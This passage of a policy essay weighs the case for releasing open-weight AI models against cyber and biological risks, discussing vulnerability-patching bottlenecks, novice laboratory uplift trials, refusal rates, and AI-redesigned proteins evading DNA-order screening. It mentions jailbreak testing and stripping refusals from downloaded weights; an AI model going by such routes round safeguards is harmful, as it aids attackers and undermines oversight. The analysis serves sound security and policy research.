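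The ledger understates the repairs, though. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that the ledger showed 202 fixes while Anthropic reported 421 on its dashboard. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, chose the harshest available comparison. Still, 421 fixes would be only 1.6% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had reported by then.

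Some of the findings may not need fixing. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. By November, the ledger also had 419 withdrawn findings and 1,654 duplicates. Duplicates waste maintainers' time, but if other people found the same flaws independently, that slightly strengthens the argument that defenders should search with the same model as attackers. The totals don't separate independent discoveries from flaws that Anthropic listed twice.

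Companies that scan their own code get through the later stages much faster. Anthropic's May update also reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the difference to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. A good-enough model used by people who can change the code may therefore protect more than a stronger model used by people who can only report flaws.

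This is a reason to give maintainers wide access to models, and open release is one way to do that. A maintainer who runs the model locally doesn't need anyone else to report the flaw, and knows which parts of the code matter. But publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers the same ability to search for flaws. They would have needed to confirm only the flaws they wanted to use, and would not have had to write patches.

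In October, six months after Glasswing began, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software. Open-weight models take roughly six months to catch up on hacking, so a head start of that length was too short for people to check most of the candidates.

In June, Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The same month it launched a free scanner that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck complains that the scanner leaves the checking to maintainers, and points out that curl decided 19 of its 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

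### Installing the patch

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how AI would affect nine common arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. He expects AI to speed up both finding flaws and writing patches, but says that writing the patch was rarely the main obstacle. Installing it usually takes much longer. An update may require a restart, break another program, or cause a widespread outage if it is faulty. Updating a service too often can also make it unstable for everything that depends on it.

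A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone write that one of them built working attacks on several serious flaws within hours, using the published descriptions, the history of the code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. By August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive was reporting that hackers could do this within minutes.

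More patches can therefore make customers who install them slowly less safe, because publishing a patch lets more people learn about a flaw that was already there. If a supplier publishes 20 patches a month and a customer takes half a month to install each, the customer has at any time about ten unpatched flaws that attackers can read about. If AI doubles the supplier's output to 40, the customer has about 20, and must install patches twice as fast to get back to ten.

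Many defenders are slow to fix flaws, although Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes they do it immediately. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

Fast patching can't stop every attack. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's count of 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. Attacks on about 29% of them began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. For the rest, the entry came first, so quick defenders had at least some warning.

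Two attacks in 2017 show the harm that delayed patching can do. WannaCry exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. It encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage. The credit agency Equifax learned in March of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Intruders got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its equipment.

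Murphy and Stone suggest that an AI system that watches network traffic and catalogues every machine would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. Lohn thinks AI could do more for defenders by testing updates than by writing them, since fear of breaking something causes much of the delay in installing them. The systems from DARPA's contest can do some of this testing. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, told Cybersecurity Dive that he spends much of his time discussing it with infrastructure operators, whose customised equipment makes patches hard to try out.

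Operators have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them by May 2026. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said that some operators didn't understand how the systems would work for them, some thought their own staff were enough, and some wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has had more success working with the Department of Health and Human Services to find and fix flaws in medical devices. Price and access don't explain the slow uptake, since the tools were cheap and open source and Theori was offering to run its own.

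In 2026, the US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help with the later stages. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and that open-source software providers are taking part. The White House wants it to reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders a prioritised list of what to fix, according to a statement quoted by Inside Privacy. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that it could also help operators who can't install a patch reduce the risk in other ways, and publicise user-written patches for software that its maker no longer supports.

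Gold Eagle depends on companies sharing what they find, and GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that they may not trust it enough. They have some reason for doubt, because the president's order gave the National Security Agency a role in forming the clearinghouse. The agency had known about the flaw behind WannaCry for years and told Microsoft only after hackers leaked it.

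### Attacks that used to lose money

Murphy and Stone call companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". Many spend little on security, partly because they think nobody will bother to attack them.

Until recently they were often right. Breaking into a company took skilled people, who were scarce and could often earn a comfortable living legally. Criminals also feared arrest. Murphy and Stone argue that AI weakens these limits because it does much of the work, helps people who lack the skills learn them, and hides the personal habits that investigators use to recognise an attacker.

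Suppose a break-in at a small firm is worth $20,000 to a criminal and 2% of attempts succeed, so each attempt is worth $400 on average. If an attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled hacker's time, it isn't worth making, however old the firm's software is. If an AI agent can make it for $50, the criminal earns $350 on average and can repeat the attack on thousands of similar firms. To make the attack unprofitable again, the firm has to cut the success rate below 0.25%, because 0.25% of $20,000 is $50. When an attempt cost $1,000, any rate below 5% was low enough.

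Attackers bear some costs only when a break-in succeeds. If extorting the victim and laundering the money takes $5,000 of human work, and 2% of attempts get that far, this adds only $100 to the average cost of an attempt. The threat of punishment can matter more. If the criminal counts the risk of arrest as a $400 cost on every attempt, even the $50 attack loses money. If AI makes attackers harder to identify and halves that figure, the attack becomes profitable again.

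More attacks also give the firm a stronger reason to spend on security. Suppose a breach would cost it $100,000 and better security would cost $30,000 a year. With one attempt a year and a 2% success rate, its expected loss is $2,000 a year, so the spending isn't worthwhile. With 50 attempts a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 64%, and the spending is clearly worthwhile. But Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to raise their spending only after an attack succeeds, and that many firms doing so at once would compete for too few security specialists. Equifax had been trying to modernise its security for two years when the intruders arrived, and it was still behind. Firms also ignore the harm to others, such as customers whose personal details are stolen.

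This argument matters for open release because the cheap attack needs a model that won't refuse over thousands of attempts, and nobody can revoke a criminal's access to a downloaded model. In August 2025, Murphy and Stone predicted a surge of attacks. The increase that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 looks like the start of it.

### Needing fewer repairs

Software suppliers can install updates automatically or run the software on their own servers, so defenders don't have to rely on every small firm to keep up. Murphy and Stone say that suppliers fix software they host much faster than customers fix copies on their own machines. If AI helps the big suppliers, it also helps their customers, who don't have to do anything themselves.

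Automatic updates work less well when one product contains another. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the internet uses for encryption, and its fix was simple. But makers of industrial controllers and network equipment had built OpenSSL into their products, so customers had to wait for the makers to rebuild and test them. This took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business never got the fix.

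Another approach is to write software in which whole classes of flaw can't occur. With formal verification, a programmer states exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that no input can make it do that. Testing, by contrast, tries only some inputs. If the proof is sound, attackers won't find that kind of flaw however much computing power they use. Rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages gives a similar but weaker benefit. Many of the worst flaws in C and C++ programs come from reading or writing the wrong part of memory, and memory-safe languages prevent most such errors.

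Neither method removes what Pesoli and colleagues call logic bugs, such as letting the wrong person approve a payment. A proof guarantees only the properties someone thought to specify, and the rules for who may do what differ between applications. Murphy and Stone add that most code in use has already been written, and that AI models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Models have improved since 2025, so this weakness may no longer hold back large companies. Small companies would still need money and staff to replace a working system.

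Pesoli and colleagues nevertheless think that cleaning up old code is one of the best uses of AI for defenders. The people who own a program have its tests, know how it should behave and can release changes, all advantages an outside attacker lacks. Pesoli and colleagues would judge such work by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, not by the number of flaws the AI reports.

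They also see open-weight models as central for defenders who can't rely on a few suppliers for price and access. Hosted models can be expensive for this work. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search and get little useful information.

But a cheaper model can cost more overall if more of its reports are false. Suppose a hosted model costs $10,000 to run and produces 100 reports, 40 of them real, while an open-weight model costs $500 and produces 400 reports, also with 40 real ones. If checking a report costs $150, each real flaw costs $625 with the hosted model and about $1,513 with the open one. An open-weight model that was nearly as accurate as the hosted one would find each real flaw for much less. Pesoli and colleagues therefore suggest using open-weight models for parts of the job, such as sorting reports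 or drafting patches, and comparing the cost of the whole process. They also want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for checking reports and writing patches before they contact its maintainers.

Even software without flaws wouldn't stop most break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of cases, stolen or misused passwords in 22% and deceptive emails in 16%. The security firm Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, found that software flaws were the most common way in, at 33%. Attackers take the easiest route that works, so if flaws become scarce, more of them will turn to stealing passwords and deceiving people.

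### The transition and the long run

Many people who worry about AI-driven hacking expect defenders to do well eventually. Anthropic's May update describes a future in which developers catch flaws before releasing software and hacking is much rarer. Anthropic sees the danger in the interim, while AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. Happe and colleagues think AI favours attackers in the short term and that defensive AI may restore the balance later.

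Murphy and Stone argue that time should help defenders, who choose what software to run and can watch everything that happens on their own networks, whereas an intruder eventually has to do something noticeable. AI that reviews every line before release should also leave fewer flaws per line, but because AI will write far more code, they don't say whether the total number of flaws will fall. For now, defenders still have to rely on the code they already have.

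Potter and colleagues (2025) found a similar prevailing view when they surveyed AI and security researchers and practitioners in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. Most expected AI to keep favouring attackers, but by a narrowing margin. The survey predates Mythos Preview, so it can't reflect how quickly AI has since improved at finding flaws or how slowly people have patched them.

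LeCun may therefore be right that the good guys will win in the 2030s but wrong about the next few years. If so, the timing of an open release matters a great deal. Releasing a model that can find thousands of flaws does more harm while most of them are unpatched, and more good once the software has improved and small defenders need a cheap way to keep checking it.

There are ways to get through the transition safely besides withholding models. Murphy and Stone propose that companies put one senior person in charge of security, measure how long they take to install patches, and keep a full list of their equipment. They want governments to pay for security audits at small firms, and to let people sue a company that loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. Such lawsuits would make companies pay for some of the harm they now pass on to their customers, and give them a reason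 to install patches before an attack.

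## Biological attacks: the barriers before an attack

A software maker can fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, but nobody can protect people in the same way against a new disease agent, because vaccines and drugs take a long time to develop, test and manufacture. Until they exist, protection comes mostly from barriers to carrying out an attack. Few people have the laboratory skills, and governments and suppliers control some of the materials. Many kinds of biological work also need made-to-order DNA, and the companies that make it can check what a customer is buying and why.

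Giving the public a capable model doesn't directly strengthen any of these barriers. If a million well-meaning people download a model that knows virology, laboratory skill doesn't become scarcer and companies don't inspect more orders. AI can help the companies that check orders, but there are few of them, and they don't need everyone else to have the same model. The premise that access leads to protection is therefore much weaker here than in cybersecurity. Before an attack, the defensive case has to rely on the model giving attackers little help.

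### Whether knowledge is what attackers lack

LeCun told TIME that a would-be bioweapon maker could learn nothing from a model that they couldn't find on Google. In Meta's 2026 essay, Zuckerberg writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He also calls for humility because there are few precedents.

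Sceptics who accept this view think something other than a lack of information stops people. They often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a task and find hard to write down, such as how to keep living cells free of contamination. A model could describe the technique perfectly and its user could still ruin every batch.

Critics reply that the barrier is lower than it sounds, or that AI can now help people over it. Jia, Bostock and Mak, who work with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, make the first argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so security professionals rely too much on people's inexperience as a safeguard. Others expect AI models to give novices the help an experienced colleague would, such as looking at a photograph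 of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong.

Biological attacks may have been rare because few people have ever wanted to carry one out, in which case better tools may change little. But if some people wanted to and lacked the skill, a tool that supplies it would make the historical record a poor guide to future risk. Researchers have tried to find out whether AI models supply that skill by giving them to novices and measuring what the novices can do.

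### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no hands-on experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for 39 half-day sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions.

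Five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off. From the sixth week, the group could also use GPT-5. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

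The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The organisers had expected far more, and so had the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed.

| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
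| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The partial results lean towards a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% learned to grow cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did so about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

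These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices learned most from watching someone's hands. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. That fits the warning from Jia and colleagues that inexperience alone is a weak defence.

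The trial tested only one of the barriers. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they didn't ask participants to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain those resources and carry out the whole project without drawing attention.

### Tests on a computer and on paper

AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity, some with AI and some without. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest set. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

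AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement, but that is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers was a little under 3.5 times as high. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

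AI didn't help on one exercise, for which every participant had received the main research paper. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper already gave participants the help that AI would have provided, although a missing part of the instructions may have distorted the result. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from AI finding and explaining published science. That information was already public, as sceptics say, but most of the novices without AI hadn't been able to use it.

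Planning an attack on paper is somewhere between answering questions and working in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an unnamed model before its release, which the researchers ran for Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They asked 527 non-experts to write hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The 139 people in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but held no degree in the subject.

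The model gave no material uplift in biology. It did in the radiological part, so Amazon added safeguards and retested before wider release. But Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. A smaller benefit in biology, or one that appeared only in revising, could therefore have gone uncounted. Experts also judged that 19% of the biological plans written with AI contained instruction as good as a specialist teacher's.

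### What newer models change

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory trial participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reports that the models often gave wrong advice, for instance on which DNA fragments to use, and that models from 2026 are markedly more accurate. Novices who failed because the model misled them might therefore succeed today, though those who failed because they lacked hands-on skill would probably still fail.

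If open-weight models lagged by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, they would have matched the models in the trial by about the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. The lag may differ in biology, but test scores support the same conclusion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the American developer's first open-weight model, compares Beam with 12 other models on practical questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions from their own field.

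High scores don't settle whether a model would help someone do laboratory work, because the models in the trial had high scores too. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but its users still mostly failed at the laboratory tasks.

Reflection AI also ran its own trial, in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total score. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

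The trial can't support that conclusion because no group worked without AI. It could show only whether Beam helped more than a model already available for download, and it was too small to show even that reliably. The one high score also matters more than the average, because security agencies worry less about the typical novice than about the rare one who does unusually well. Ten people are too few to estimate how rare such novices are.

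All of these trials involved beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. They resemble the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply knowledge they couldn't have produced themselves. Nobody has run a trial like Hong and colleagues' with trained biologists, who are harder to recruit and would need stricter oversight.

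Evidence of this kind is also slow to produce. An article from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what one of the laboratory trial's organisers learned from running it. The trial took a small team more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The article proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening a hosted model's safeguards if one finds a problem. It adds that this plan doesn't work for releases that can't be rolled back. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing the weights.

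The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is only a judgement, but it implies that they think barriers other than skill would still do much to prevent outbreaks.

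### Safeguards on open-weight models

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions before they publish its weights, and some put much more effort into this than others. Reflection AI put 398 high-risk requests to the same 13 models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Every model answered at least 97% of a separate set of harmless biology questions, so the stricter models remained about as useful for ordinary questions. But 149 of the high-risk requests concerned legitimate research that someone could misuse, and scientists doing that research would find the stricter models less helpful.

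CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, found a similar divide. It reported in July that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much, and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI warned that its tests measured only what someone could get by prompting, not by removing the refusals from a downloaded copy.

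Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of how well an open-weight model resists a determined user. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be harder to undo than refusals, but Reflection AI's filtering dealt with things like personal data and sexual content, and the company says it will add filters for particular harms in future models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open-weight model, describes a more realistic test. Its developers gave early access to the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for nuclear, biological and chemical protection. The evaluation covered versions with the refusals removed and compared their answers with what a quick web search would find.

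Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially changing the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, though only by a fraction of a point. Critics of marginal risk complain that a model can score highest on relevant knowledge and still count as not materially adding to the risk.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that worried the company. Anthropic could detect this research and block the scientists because it hosts the model. If they had been running downloaded weights, no developer would have known. We can't infer that any of them meant harm, but they were trained people, whom the novice trials leave out.

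### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that manufacture it to order. Many of these companies screen their orders. Software compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and if it finds a match, a person looks into the customer and the purpose of the order. Screening does not depend on which AI model the customer used, if any.

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of how AI affects this check, led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. AI protein-design tools can rewrite a known harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein might still work. The researchers generated many such versions on a computer and ran them through four screening programs. The programs' results differed widely, and one caught only about a quarter of the redesigned sequences.

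The researchers privately told the software's makers and government officials what they had found, and helped write updates before publishing. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so they couldn't say how many would have been harmful.

This is the closest that biology comes to finding and patching a software flaw, and in some ways it went better than patching usually does. The fix had to reach only a few software makers and the DNA companies that use their products, not many small organisations that might never install it. But the remaining gap is harder to tolerate, because one missed order could contribute to much greater harm than one unpatched computer. The update also does nothing about orders placed with companies that don't screen, and Gounder points to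 gaps in the American rules on screening.

The episode gives some support to the idea that good AI can defend against bad AI. The researchers found the weakness by running openly available design tools, which an attacker could also have used. Without access to those tools, defenders might not have found it.

The researchers' next steps are less helpful to the case for open release. They kept the problem confidential until the fixes were ready, and still didn't publish everything. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, vets people who ask for the sensitive data and methods. A handful of specialists with early access did the work, much as in a defender-first window. Wider access would have helped only if someone outside that group had found the problem sooner or written a better fix.

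### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

Zuckerberg mainly proposes to reduce biological and chemical risk by limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials. He expects it to be "easier to regulate and control physical components than the spread of knowledge". Meta's essay also asks regulators to approve new treatments faster, which would help after an attack.

Controlling materials has much to recommend it, because a company can still refuse to ship a package after a model has been downloaded and can't be recalled. The controls also cover people who learned from a textbook or a hosted model with weak safeguards. And they could offset a fair amount of the help AI gives attackers. Suppose that checks on materials stop 90% of the people who could otherwise carry out an attack. If AI makes success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely, as Hong and colleagues estimate for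 a typical task, the checks would have to stop about 93% to keep the danger the same. If AI makes success four times as likely, they would have to stop 97.5%. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't lead more people to try and doesn't help anyone get the materials.

The laboratory trial can't show how strong these controls are, because every participant received the materials. Gounder's account of the gaps suggests that the controls are weaker than the proposal needs. Strengthening them would take laws requiring every DNA company to screen its orders, inspectors to enforce those laws, and agreements with other countries so that buyers couldn't avoid screening by ordering from abroad.

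Critics of open release could support all of Zuckerberg's proposal. It implies that in biology, public access to good models won't keep bad actors in check, which is part of the critics' argument. The plan relies on governments and suppliers to decide what people may buy. Defenders' extra computing power, on which he relies elsewhere in the essay, would contribute little beyond better screening software. He warns that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralised power, but his plan also restricts individuals, by limiting what they can buy from DNA suppliers instead of their access to models.

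Regulating purchases of dangerous biological material instead of withholding models may be a good trade. Most people will never want to buy such material, whereas millions might use a model that can answer biology questions to understand an illness or study for an exam. But the regulation has to be in place when the weights are released, and Meta announced Muse Glimmer before it was.

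## Biological attacks: the response after a release

If every barrier fails and somebody releases a disease agent, defenders can finally use their advantages, such as having more scientists, laboratories, money and computing power. The outcome depends on whether they can stop the disease faster than it spreads.

### Four advantages for attackers and one for defenders

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, an August 2025 paper for the research institute RAND, Casey Aveggio and three co-authors concluded that biology favours the attacker, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarises the five asymmetries behind that judgement.

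Four differences between attack and defence favour attackers. A pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself, whereas people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but billions of vaccine doses cost billions of dollars, and governments have to keep paying for stockpiles and response teams even when nothing happens. Scientists know of more than 1,500 human pathogens, not counting engineered variants, and an attacker needs only one and can choose when and where to release it. Attackers can also fail many times and try again, while a single failure by defenders could lead to a global catastrophe.

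Defenders have better access to tools and knowledge. Governments, universities and drug companies have money, facilities and open scientific exchange, while attackers have to work in secret. LeCun and Zuckerberg base their case for open release on this kind of advantage. Aveggio and colleagues also credit defenders with it but still find that attackers have the overall advantage, so in biology, better resources may not be enough for defenders to prevail.

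They also think this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes it easier to use. Open release may speed that up. A vaccine company already employs virologists, so it would probably learn less from a downloadable model with knowledge of virology than someone working alone in secret would. But a public laboratory in a poor country might gain a lot.

The attackers' advantages are smaller for some threats than for others. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* treats the idea of a single balance as a misconception, and biology is a good example. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so an attack doesn't grow while defenders prepare, and antibiotics work if patients get them early. Money spent on vaccines and hospitals also protects people from natural outbreaks, so only part of it is a cost of defending against attacks. The argument that attackers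 have the advantage is strongest for a new agent that spreads quickly through the air.

Bengio and colleagues also report that offence has the advantage in biosecurity for now and that AI may increase it. But they cite only the RAND study, so their report adds no independent evidence. The judgement is based on reasoning, because nobody has measured the balance between offence and defence.

### Why equal AI doesn't make the two sides equally fast

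Suppose health officials notice an outbreak at 100 cases. If cases double every *d* days, there will be 100 × 2^(*t*/*d*) cases *t* days later. Doubling every 7 days produces about 2 million cases in 100 days, and doubling every 14 days produces about 14,000.

| Days since officials noticed | Cases, doubling every 7 days | Cases, doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14,000 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 2 million | 14,000 |
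| 200 | more than the world's population | 2 million |
| 326 | more than the world's population | 1 billion |

The formula ignores immunity and the precautions that frightened people take, so it eventually produces impossible numbers. It is a fair guide only to the early weeks, but that is when defenders have no vaccine.

Defenders remain at a disadvantage even when both sides have the same AI, because the attacker's work ends when the outbreak begins. If a new model halves the time each side spends on research and planning, the attacker is ready sooner, and the pathogen then spreads as fast as it would have without the model. The defenders design a vaccine in half the time, but they still have to test it on people, manufacture it and vaccinate everyone.

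Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 on 2 December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research internationally, wants to have a vaccine ready in 100 days. CEPI's own scientific case for the goal allows 200 to 300 days for a disease unlike those researchers have already studied.

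### What AI has shortened

Design took very little of the 326 days. The leading COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and their developers had candidates within days of seeing the virus's sequence. Scientists can design the code in hours once they know a pathogen's sequence, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026) that argues for mRNA as a national defence technology. Its author co-founded a company that develops RNA medicines, but the claim about design is not controversial. An AI that designed the code in a minute would save only those hours.

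AI could save more time against an unfamiliar pathogen. In 2020 vaccine designers already knew which part of the virus to show the immune system, because other scientists had studied related coronaviruses for two decades. Without that knowledge, choosing the target could take months. AI still can't reliably choose it, but it may offer another way to protect people. In 2025 the biochemist David Baker's laboratory used AI to design new antibodies that attach to a chosen spot on a target, and confirmed by imaging that they did. Moderna had already shown in 2021 that an mRNA injection could make people's cells produce an antibody against the chikungunya virus. An mRNA injection that makes cells produce an AI-designed antibody could protect people without anyone having to find a good vaccine target.

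Nobody has yet assembled that combination into a working response to a new disease. An antibody can attach to a virus without stopping it, so scientists would have to test many designs in the laboratory. Viruses also change, and by early 2023 variants of Omicron had become resistant to every virus-targeting antibody treatment that American regulators had authorised for COVID-19. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described faster development of medical countermeasures as a potential benefit of AI.

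AI has done much less to shorten trials, manufacture and delivery. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and American regulators then wanted about two months of safety data on at least half of them. Together, these waits take roughly 80 days, and more computing power doesn't speed up the immune response.

Zuckerberg proposes streamlining how regulators test and approve treatments. The American regulator took three weeks to review Pfizer's application, so abolishing the review would still have left more than 300 of the 326 days. Three weeks matter in a fast outbreak, because cases that double weekly grow eightfold in that time. But most of the delay comes from collecting evidence, and accepting less of it would expose healthy people to unknown side effects and might make them less willing to take the vaccine.

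The most promising way to speed up approval is to collect more of the evidence before an outbreak. Regulators already let manufacturers update flu vaccines each year without repeating large trials, because they know how the basic product behaves. If companies tested mRNA vaccines against many families of virus in advance, regulators could treat a new vaccine similarly. Zuckerberg's proposal makes sense in this form, although it needs money and volunteers years before anyone knows which vaccine the world will need.

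In *The Defender's Advantage*, the blogger aghuff argues that synthetic biology lets defenders work faster than attackers can, provided governments fund and govern it well. An attacker has to succeed at one specific thing in secret, while defenders can collaborate openly. That is a good reason to doubt that attacks will be easy to prepare. But once an outbreak has begun, defenders have to keep up with the pathogen, and how fast it spreads doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

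### Slowing a disease that nobody has identified

The best reply is that defenders don't have to wait for a vaccine, because some measures work against any airborne germ, including one nobody has seen before.

These measures can make a large difference even if they work imperfectly. Suppose each infected person infects two others a week later, so cases double weekly. If masks and cleaner air prevent 29% of infections, each person infects about 1.4 others, and cases double every two weeks instead. After 100 days, there are about 14,000 cases rather than 2 million. Preventing half of all infections would stop the growth.

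The measures also don't have to be in place everywhere to help. If half of all infections happen in shared buildings such as schools and offices, equipment that blocks 60% of the infections there prevents 30% overall. Infections at home would continue, which limits how much any programme for shared buildings can do.

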